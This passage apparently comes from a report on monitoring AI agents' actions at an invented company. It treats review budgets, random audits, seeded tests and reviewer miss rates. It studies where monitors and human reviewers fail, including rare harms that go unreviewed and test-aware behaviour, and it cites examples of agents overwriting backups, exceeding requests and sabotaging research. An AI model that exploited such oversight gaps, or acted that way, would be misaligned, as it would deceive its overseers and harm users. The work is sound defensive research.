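A company that uses only its ranking to choose which flags to review has a *selective labels* problem, meaning that people learn the truth about a case only if an earlier decision went a certain way. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only selected patients get the definitive test.

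Bail decisions are a common example. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes algorithms that predict whether a defendant would miss a court date if released before trial. The records contain that outcome only for defendants whom a judge released, so nobody can check the predictions for those who stayed in jail.

At the company, the problem can make the check permanently miss one type of harm. Suppose 20 of the 37 harmful flags below the cut-off each week involve agents overwriting backups, which the check always scores low. After a year, reviewers have produced 26,000 verdicts, about 3,000 of them "harmful", and none of those 3,000 involves a backup. If the company retrains its check on these verdicts, the new version will have no examples that would lead it to score such actions higher. It may even score them lower, because the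 few backup commands reviewers saw were harmless.

Testing the new version on the same verdicts would not expose the mistake, because every harmful action in the records had ranked above the cut-off. The old ranking therefore appears to have a recall of 100%.

Statisticians can correct for selective labels under two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out. First, among cases that look the same in the records, the choice of which to examine must be unrelated to the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being examined, which *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes is rarely reasonable to assume when labels are selective. Judges often break the first condition, because they see things in court that the records leave out. The company meets it, because it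 selects by a score that it has on file. But the company breaks the second condition, because a flag below the cut-off has no chance of review. A random audit meets that condition by giving every flag some chance of review.

### Why appeals reveal only false alarms

Companies often publish enforcement figures with the same gap. Anthropic (2026) reported in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

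Appeals give some evidence about false alarms. Anthropic reversed more than 10% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is hard to infer from either number, because people with a good case may be more likely to appeal, and others may open a new account instead of appealing.

The numbers of appeals and reversals don't measure misses, because a user who broke the rules and kept the account has nothing to appeal. Those numbers could have been the same if Anthropic's detection had missed ten times as many violators. Complaints from victims reveal some misses, but only where somebody noticed the harm.

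### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the company picks 500 of its 9,594 unread flags at random, and reviewers find nothing harmful. If a share p of the unread flags were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 500 = 0.6%

This is the *rule of three*, which gives 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3/n after n clean reviews. For the company, a clean sample of 500 puts that limit at 0.6%, so up to about 58 of the 9,594 unread flags could be harmful actions. The real number is 37, and with that many the company would still draw a clean sample of 500 about one week in seven.

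The rule works poorly for very small samples, but an exact calculation also shows that finding no damage in a small sample doesn't rule out a high rate of damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on administrative tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract, and counted the runs that did damage. For tasks with no damage in 8 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate reached 36.9%. With no damage in 16 runs, it reached 20.6%. On one task, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs. If the true rate is 12.5%, a test of 8 runs would find no damage about a third of the time.

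Actions that the check never flagged are much harder to audit because there are so many of them. The table shows the maximum number of harmful actions per week that could remain, with 95% confidence, if every randomly chosen action turned out to be harmless.

| Random reviews, all harmless | Limit among unread flags | Limit among never-flagged actions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (one week's budget) | 58 | 5,900 |
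| 2,600 (50 a week for a year) | 11 | 1,100 |
| 26,000 (a year's whole budget) | 1 | 114 |
| 600,000 | below 1 | 5 |

Only 5 of the company's never-flagged actions each week are harmful. To bring the limit down to that rate, reviewers would have to read about 600,000 never-flagged actions, which would take the whole team 23 years. A sample that large would contain three harmful actions on average, so the company would also need luck to find none. A clean sample of 500 proves almost nothing here, because the limit it gives, 5,900, is 59 times the number of harmful actions in the whole company.

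All these limits assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors with 90 minutes per case separated sabotaged work from honest work with an AUC of only 0.59. If the company's reviewers recognised half of the harmful actions they read, the limit of 58 would double to about 115.

### Estimating the number of misses

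Over a longer period, a random audit will find some harmful actions, and the company can use them to estimate how many it misses. Suppose it ranks flags as before but uses only 450 of its weekly reviews on the top of the list and the other 50 on flags drawn at random from the remaining 9,644. Reviewers then find only about two fewer harmful actions a week. They find 56 at the top of the list, and 39 are among the remaining flags.

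The company cannot simply add up what reviewers find, because a randomly chosen flag stands for many others that nobody read. *Inverse-probability weighting*, which Horvitz and Thompson introduced in 1952, corrects for this:

estimated number of harmful actions = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over all reviewed actions. yᵢ is 1 if action i is harmful and 0 if it is not, and πᵢ is the probability that the company would select it for review. Each of the top 450 has a probability of 1, so it counts once. Each of the others has a probability of 50/9,644, so it counts about 193 times.

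The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average. A harmful action with a 1 in 193 chance of being checked adds 193 to the sum if it is checked and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. But any single week's estimate is nearly useless. The true number of harmful flags is 95, while the estimate is 56 in the roughly four weeks out of five when the audit finds nothing harmful, and 249 in a week when it finds one harmful action.

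A year of audits gives a better estimate. About 10 of 2,600 randomly chosen flags will be harmful, which would imply 37 harmful flags below the cut-off each week (95% confidence interval 18 to 68). The company could then estimate that its reviewers find 60% of the harmful flags, with a range of 45% to 76%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would rule out any claim that they find 90%.

The company can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects more harm. Ranks 451 to 2,000 contain 27 of the 39 harmful actions, and the remaining 8,094 flags contain the other 12. If the company draws 25 flags from each group instead of 50 from the whole, it finds more than twice as many harmful actions. The typical error of the yearly estimate also falls, from about 12 harmful actions a week to about 10. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the company is wrong about where the harm is, as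 long as every flag has some chance of being selected.

The same method fails for actions that the check never flagged. If the company sampled 50 of those a week, it would expect to find a harmful one about once every 76 years, and that find would add almost 20,000 to the week's estimate of harmful actions.

The number of harmful actions is also easier to estimate than the total harm they cause. With the heavy-tailed harms described earlier, the worst 1% of cases account for 46% of the expected harm. A year's audit that finds ten harmful actions has about a 90% chance of including none of those worst cases, so it would usually underestimate the total harm.

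### Recall targets in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court case obliges one side to hand over all relevant documents from a large collection. In *technology-assisted review*, software ranks the documents, lawyers read from the top, and the software learns from their decisions. The lawyers need to know when they can stop. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) reports that courts have penalised parties for missing a promised level of recall.

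Some lawyers use a measure called *elusion*, the share of unread documents that are relevant. When relevant documents are rare, elusion is low even if recall is poor, which is the same weakness Axelsson found in the absence of an alarm. At the company, elusion is 0.004%, although reviewers miss 42% of the harmful actions.

Lawyers also commonly read down the ranking until relevant documents seem to have run out, draw a random sample from the rest, and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise they resume reading and test again later. Lewis and colleagues point out that repeated tests make the result too optimistic, because the process tends to stop when a sample happens to look good. The company would have this problem if it drew 500 unread flags at random every week and announced success after the first sample with no harmful actions. With 37 harmful actions among the unread flags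 every week, it would have a 77% chance of announcing success within ten weeks.

Cormack and Grossman proposed a "Target rule" that avoids this bias. Before the main review, lawyers read documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then review documents in ranked order until they have reached all ten. If they had reached only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance of having reached all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The lawyers can therefore be at least 95% confident that recall is 70% or more. Lewis and colleagues calculated that ten documents are enough for 95% confidence in a recall of 74%, and that nine would be enough for 70%.

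They also generalised the rule so that lawyers need not find every sampled document. With r relevant documents in the sample and a recall target t, lawyers stop when the ranking has led them to j of the r, where j is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ C(r, i) × tⁱ × (1 − t)^(r − i) ≥ 0.95, summed from i = 0 to j − 1

C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. The sum is the chance that fewer than j sampled documents would have turned up by the point where recall reaches t. For a target of 80%, the rule gives these stopping points:

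| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the ranking must reach | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With a small sample, lawyers have to read much further than the target requires, because a single low-ranked document in the sample can prolong the whole review. Lewis and colleagues tested this on nine categories in a standard text collection, reading in batches of 200 and repeating each test with 100 different samples. In one category, the worst sample of 14 kept the review going until batch 759 of 805. In another, the worst case with a sample of 14 required 14 times as much reading as the worst case with a sample of 30. But a small sample required the least reading for a category so rare that finding each relevant document at random meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones.

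That last result matters most for the company. Reviewers sampling its flags at random would have to read about 3,200 to find 30 harmful actions, which would use their full budget for more than six weeks. If they sampled from all actions, they would have to read about 300,000. Lewis and colleagues say that having 1% to 3% of documents relevant is typical or even low for legal work. The share of the company's flags that are harmful, 0.94%, is just below that range, but the share of all its actions is far below it.

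The company also cannot keep reading until it reaches a target, because its budget ends at 500. But it can use the same sample to measure recall. If 18 of 30 harmful flags found by random sampling would have ranked above the cut-off, recall among flagged actions is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 77%.

### Finding tax evasion and measuring it

Tax authorities have to find evasion and also estimate how much they miss. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does both. To collect unpaid tax, the IRS audits returns that a risk model flags as suspicious. In a separate programme, it audits about 15,000 returns a year, chosen at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. It uses these random audits to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between what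 taxpayers owe and what they pay. One estimate put the gap at $441 billion.

The IRS also trains its risk model on the random audits and leaves out the results of the targeted ones. This avoids the selective labels problem, but the random audits are expensive and burden people who have done nothing wrong. Henderson and colleagues therefore tested whether one set of audits could serve the purposes of both kinds.

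The researchers treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population of taxpayers, because the true result of each audit was known. Each year, every method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, which is close to the share of flags that the invented company can read. Results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice, so all methods began with two years of random selection. They repeated the test on 20 random subsets of the data.

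| Selection and estimate | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| The same with about 10% chosen at random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same selection, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
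| Adaptive bin sampling, weighted estimate | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All chosen at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the error across the repeated tests. *Adaptive bin sampling*, the researchers' own method, can select some of the highest-risk returns with certainty. It then groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. Because it records each return's probability of selection, it can use inverse-probability weighting.

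Choosing about 10% of audits at random reduced the tax found by 5%, which was within the margin of error, and cut the bias of the model's estimate by more than half. Choosing every audit at random reduced revenue by more than two-thirds.

Which estimate to use is less clear. Henderson and colleagues favour their unbiased method, partly because US agencies are legally required to produce statistically valid estimates. But its results varied so much that any one year's figure could easily be wrong by 30%. The model's estimate with some random audits was typically wrong by about 10%, counting both bias and spread, though nobody can guarantee that its bias will stay small. A model that gives harmful backup commands low scores will also predict that there are few of them, and it needs enough random examples to correct this error.

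The IRS also has a much easier sampling problem than the company. Nearly half of the random audits in the study found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so 600 audits gave the model about 280 cases to learn from. If the company spent a year's 26,000 reviews on actions chosen at random, it would find two or three harmful ones. If it chose at random from only the flagged actions, it would find about 245, but none of the kinds that the check misses.

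### Planting harmful actions

When real harm is too rare to sample, the company can run a seeded test, in which it plants harmful actions or realistic records of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a standard measure based on such tests. It is by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They say AI companies should report to government the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden security hole, that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

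This end-to-end miss rate covers every stage at which a harmful action can get lost. At the company it would be

miss rate = 1 − P(flagged) × P(above the cut-off, if flagged) × P(recognised, if read)

= 1 − 0.95 × 0.616 × 1 ≈ 42%

Seeded tests take far less reviewer time than random audits. If the company planted 100 harmful actions over several months, it could measure the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points, and reviewers would read only the 58 or so that ranked above the cut-off. A random audit of 2,600 flags gives a less precise estimate and covers only flagged actions. Seeded tests would also show the company at which stage each missed action was lost, and so whether it needs a better check, a better ranking or more reviewers.

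AI companies already test their automated monitors in this way. Apollo Research has planted failures in real records of agents' work to test Anthropic's auto mode and a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. Anthropic's staff review about 50 cases each week, drawn from about 100,000 flagged transcripts, so a planted flaw could easily be flagged but never reviewed by a person.

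US regulators require comparable tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. At airports, software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices them, which is called *threat image projection*.

The airport evidence suggests that such tests can identify the better officers but overstate how many real items they find. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, with almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who detected more of the projected weapons also did better in the covert tests, but officers found only 79% of the real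 items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who detects 90% of projected weapons should not be expected to find 90% of real ones.

One reason is that planted items can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images, and the officers judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that officers may learn to look for signs of projection instead of weapons.

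Familiarity may be another reason. The detection rate for projected weapons rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have started to recognise the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. The data could not separate the two explanations.

Planted agent actions could mislead a company in the same ways. Staff can plant only harms they have thought of, and those are likely to be the harms the check already detects. Suppose the planted actions score 2.5 on average, while real harmful ones score 2. Then 79% of the flagged planted actions would rank above the cut-off, compared with 62% of the flagged harmful ones, and the company would measure a miss rate of 25% when the true rate is 42%. Pistillo and colleagues add that both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect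 a test, so the results probably overstate real detection.

Seeded tests are more dependable for comparisons. If the company plants similar actions every month and the miss rate rises from 25% to 35%, something has probably got worse, even if neither figure is accurate. Random audits can also make the planted actions more realistic, because staff can plant variations of the real harmful actions that audits find below the cut-off.

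### Unpredictable review as a deterrent

Random review might also deter harm. Economists and computer scientists study deterrence with *inspection games*, in which an inspector who cannot check everything faces someone who may break the rules. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that audits whether employees look at patients' records without good reason. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record, and the employee, who knows these probabilities, then decides whether to snoop.

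Suppose the employee gains g if nobody notices and loses L if caught, and the hospital audits with probability p. On average, snooping is worth

(1 − p) × g − p × L

An employee who gets nothing from behaving well will be deterred if this is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ g / (g + L)

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the unpaid amount plus a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, g is 5 and L is 100, so the state would have to catch about 4.8% of evaders to make evasion unprofitable.

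A strict ranking does badly by this standard because it reviews only the actions above the cut-off, so p is zero for every action below it. No penalty can deter someone who is certain of not being checked. Random review raises p above zero for every action, and it still works if everyone knows the policy. Blocki and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an audit system should not depend on keeping its rules secret.

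A small team may still be unable to do enough random reviews to reach the required probability. With 50 random reviews among 9,644 flags, p is about 0.5%, which deters only if the loss is at least 192 times the gain. If the loss were nine times the gain, p would have to be 10%, or 964 random reviews a week. The hospital could raise the penalty instead, but Blocki and colleagues treat harsh punishment as harmful to the hospital because it creates a fearful workplace. The hospital can also vary p across types of action. In the model Das and colleagues use, the probability needed to deter a false claim rises with what the claimant would gain from it. By that logic, a company would audit changes to payment rules more often than file edits.

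Deterrence may not work on AI agents, for several reasons. Many harmful actions are mistakes, and an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake has not weighed the chance of being caught. Employees also hear about colleagues who lost their jobs, but an agent may know nothing about the audit policy or past penalties unless its developers include them in its instructions or training. It is also unclear what would count as a loss to an agent. The prospect of being shut down or retrained deters an agent only if this would interfere with its goals and the agent takes that into account.

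The formula applies more directly during training, where developers set the rewards. If g is the reward for a harmful shortcut and L the penalty when an audit finds it, the shortcut has a negative average reward once p exceeds g / (g + L). But a system learns from the penalties it receives, and it would receive very few for a rare action that reviewers audit 0.5% of the time. Even frequent penalties may not be enough, as Saunders and colleagues found in their Atari experiments.

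## How reviewers perform when harmful actions are rare

The company's 58% recall is correct only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they read. If they miss 30% of those, they find about 41 of the week's 100 harmful actions instead of 58. The other 17 may do more damage than unread actions, because the company's records list them as harmless. If the company retrains its check on those verdicts, the check will score similar actions lower.

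A 30% miss rate is realistic, at least for people searching images. Volunteers looking for tools in photographs and radiologists looking for breast cancer both missed about 30% of what they were looking for when it appeared in roughly one image in 100.

### The low-prevalence effect

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*.

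In another of their experiments, volunteers looked for several kinds of target at once. They missed 11% of a kind that appeared in 44% of the pictures, 25% of a kind that appeared in 10%, and 52% of a kind that appeared in 1%. Targets overall were common, so the volunteers must have been responding to the rarity of each kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a more extreme case, a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

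Researchers usually explain the effect with signal detection theory. Each item gives the observer some impression of being a target, and the observer answers "yes" if the impression is stronger than a threshold called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity* is how well the impressions separate targets from everything else. A stricter criterion produces more misses but fewer false alarms, while lower sensitivity makes both errors harder to avoid.

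*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criteria for reporting a target became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Observers also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

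Some researchers offer other explanations. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, blamed haste. Their observers often knew they had seen a target but answered too quickly, and they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, observers still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches for targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If so, shorter sessions might help reviewers more than changing what they expect to find.

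### Radiologists and airport screeners

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight.

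Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the effect they found smaller.

False positives fell less than a change in criterion alone would predict. They went from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, and the difference was not statistically significant. Under the standard model with normal distributions, a change in criterion large enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% would have cut false positives to about 10%. The radiologists may also have been less able to tell cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, though the comparison is rough because it pools the results of many readers.

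*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the effect in airport staff too. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined.

### Which remedies work

Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies in later experiments, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was a burst of trials with many targets, in which observers were told after each trial whether they had been right, and it also raised false alarms.

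In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered trials that always contained a target through the task, instead of presenting them in a burst. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and the T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 target trials raised detection in the ordinary trials as much as a burst did, without a significant rise in false alarms. In a harder version with two possible targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

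The benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. When people searched for both T and O but every added trial contained a T, they got no better at finding O. A company's seeded tests, besides measuring reviewers' performance, might therefore make them more alert, but only to harms like the ones it plants.

Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment suggests that the extra trials work by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Consistent with this, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made observers' criteria for reporting a target even stricter when targets were rare, probably because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Telling reviewers after each harmless flag that they judged it correctly could therefore make them less likely to recognise the next harmful one.

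Another remedy is to have observers pick the item most like the target in every image, whether or not a target is present. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, this greatly reduced the effect. Becker and colleagues point out that this method produces a suspect in every image. When other researchers asked observers to pick a suspect and then decide whether it was really a target, the effect returned. Reviewers of flagged actions face a similar yes-or-no decision, because the check has already picked out the suspects.

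Two people could read each item instead, but the evidence that this reduces the effect is mixed, and it halves the number of items a team can cover. If two of the company's reviewers read each of the top 250 flags, they would see 46 harmful actions. If each reviewer independently missed 30% of these, together they would recognise about 42, almost the same as the 41 the team finds by reading 500 flags once. They would find fewer if both tended to miss the same ones.

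### Alert fatigue, vigilance and automation bias

Reviewers can miss harmful actions for three other reasons that are easy to confuse with rarity. *Alert fatigue* sets in when people have seen so many needless alerts that they stop paying attention to them. In the *decline of vigilance*, attention falls the longer someone keeps watch. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's judgement even when it is wrong. A company could tell the four effects apart by giving reviewers similar harmful actions under different conditions:

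| Effect | Cause of the misses | Revealing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Low-prevalence effect | Harmful actions are rare | Lists with few and many harmful actions |
| Alert fatigue | Earlier alerts were needless | After many and few false alerts |
| Decline of vigilance | The reviewer has been working for a long time | Early and late in a shift |
| Automation bias | The reviewer defers to the check | With and without the check's score on display |

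Anthropic measured how people's attention to an agent's requests declines, in a test that the software vendor Hyrax summarised on its blog in August 2026. Testers using Claude Code had to approve or block its commands, 1,053 of which were dangerous. They blocked 143 of these (13.6%), and an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

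This looks like alert fatigue, but the number of prompts rises with time on the task, so the drop could also be a decline in vigilance. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier. If the company's reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions they read, they would find 8 a week. Dedicated reviewers should do better, since they are not also trying to finish a coding task.

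In classic vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals that they could miss in a moment's inattention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays on display until the reader moves on. A flagged action also stays available until the reviewer moves on, so a short lapse matters less, though a tired reviewer may dismiss the action sooner.

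As an example of automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. They also note that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers who can see that a flag scored just above the cut-off may therefore dismiss it too quickly. The company could hide the scores until reviewers have given a verdict.

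### People who approve agents' actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone does not show that they are careless. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if 99% are safe, a careful user should approve more than 97%. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read some requests closely. But they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.

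A better test includes actions that people should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance for when the assistant should act, ask or refrain.

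| Who decided which actions to refer | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every action referred) | 18 | 39% | 40% |
| A language model | 10 | 70% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% |

People who reviewed every action took about eight seconds per decision and let through 40% of the overreach. Those who saw only the actions the model referred to them took about twelve seconds and let through slightly more. Approval rates varied greatly by action: in the first group, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport without being asked, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, and nobody stood to lose real money or data, so the study probably overstates how often people would approve the same actions in their own accounts.

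Some users of coding agents stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and identified user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, it showed a command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

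Giving reviewers more information does not necessarily help them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a detailed record of an agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

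### From pictures to transcripts

A reviewer of agents' actions, like a radiologist, examines one item at a time for something that is usually absent, and can take as long as the workload allows. But in most of the image experiments, observers knew exactly what a target looked like, and everything they needed was on the screen. An agent's transcript may run to hundreds of steps, and the evidence of harm may be in a file that the transcript only mentions. Steps that are each acceptable can also combine to cause harm. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a display meant to help reviewers spot such combinations by linking an action to earlier ones according to their combined consequences.

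Image searchers mostly have enough sensitivity but too strict a criterion, so encouraging them to say "yes" more often helps them find many of the targets they would otherwise miss. Transcript readers may lack sensitivity, as did the auditors who looked for sabotaged research, whose AUC was only 0.59. If their impressions followed normal distributions, an auditor with a criterion loose enough to catch 70% of the sabotage would also accuse 58% of the honest researchers. Raising the share of sabotage among the cases they review would help such auditors little, because they need better evidence or more expertise.

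Whether an action is harmful is also partly a matter of definition, and rarity can have the opposite effect by broadening that definition. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline cases into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include cases they would previously have left out. Reviewers who rarely see serious harm and never learn whether they were right might therefore begin to report trivial problems as harmful. They would miss less, but investigators would spend time on each needless report.

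### How the length of the list affects recognition

Wolfe's volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. If rarity affects the company's reviewers in the same way, the length of their list changes both how many harmful actions they read and how many of those they recognise. The table is based on the assumptions that the miss rate rises by the same amount each time the share of harmful actions halves, and that it depends on the average share across the whole list.

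| Flags read, from the top | Share harmful | Harmful actions read | Miss rate | Harmful actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 31 | 10% | 28 |
| 500 | 12% | 58 | 16% | 49 |
| 1,000 | 7% | 71 | 18% | 58 |
| 3,610 | 2.5% | 90 | 25% | 68 |
| 10,094 | 0.9% | 95 | 30% | 66 |

On these assumptions, reviewers using a good ranking would see about twelve times as many harmful actions as they would in random order. They would also recognise a larger share of the ones they see, so they would find about fifteen times as many. The table also shows that a hundred people reading every flag would find slightly fewer harmful actions than 36 people reading the 3,610 top-ranked flags.

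That reversal would disappear if reviewers worked in ranked order and adjusted to what they had recently seen. They would then be as alert at the top of a long list as at the top of a short one, and reading further could only add to the total. However, they would be least alert near the cut-off, where only one flag in 27 is harmful and they may also be tired. Shuffling the 500 flags would spread the harmful ones more evenly through the week, but it would also delay the most urgent reviews.

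The evidence that a longer list makes reviewers more likely to miss a target is fairly strong for images, where both volunteers and radiologists missed more when targets were rarer. For agents' actions, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's test, in which people blocked fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. That test concerns the number of prompts, not the share that were dangerous.

The evidence that reviewers recognize harmful actions more often when a list contains a higher share of them comes from experiments that added known targets rather than ranking real ones. Yan's results suggest otherwise, since people who saw mostly overreach approved it about as often as those who saw a mixture. But overreach was common in every group, and the low-prevalence effect concerns much rarer events. Reviewers may also raise more false alarms when the list has a higher share of harmful actions.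 At the radiologists' two false positive rates, they would wrongly report between 88 and 119 of the 442 harmless actions in the top 500.

Reviewers can miss a rare kind of harm even when harmful actions overall are common on their list. If one database deletion a week reaches the top 500, deletions make up 0.2% of what reviewers read, although 12% of the list is harmful. Players of the baggage game missed most items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A harm's severity may partly make up for its rarity, because people pay more attention to what matters to them. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when the reward for finding them was higher. The company could likewise tell reviewers which rare actions would do the most damage.

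Reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of the harmful actions in a random audit than at the top of the ranked list, because only about one in 260 of the company's unread flags is harmful. If they missed 30% of the harmful actions in the audits, a year of audits would lead the company to estimate 26 harmful flags below the cut-off each week instead of 37. Mixing the audited flags in with high-scoring ones, without telling reviewers which are which, might reduce this error.

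## AI reviewers between the flag and the human

The invented company's reviewers can read only 500 of the week's 10,094 flags, and they recognise harm less reliably when it is rare. A second AI model could read every flag first and dismiss the harmless ones. People would then have a shorter list with a higher share of harmful actions.

### A second reading of every flag

The first check has to be cheap because it examines a million actions a week. A stronger model that reads only the flags can cost far more per action. It can read the agent's earlier steps, open the file the agent changed and summarise the case for a human reviewer. If the stronger model costs 50 times as much per action as the first check, running it only on the flags adds about half to the company's monitoring bill. Running it on every action would multiply the bill by about 50.

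Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the flagged harmful actions and 4% of the flagged harmless ones. It then passes on about 86 harmful actions and 400 harmless ones, which fits within the review budget.

| What people read | Actions read | Harmful actions among them | Precision |
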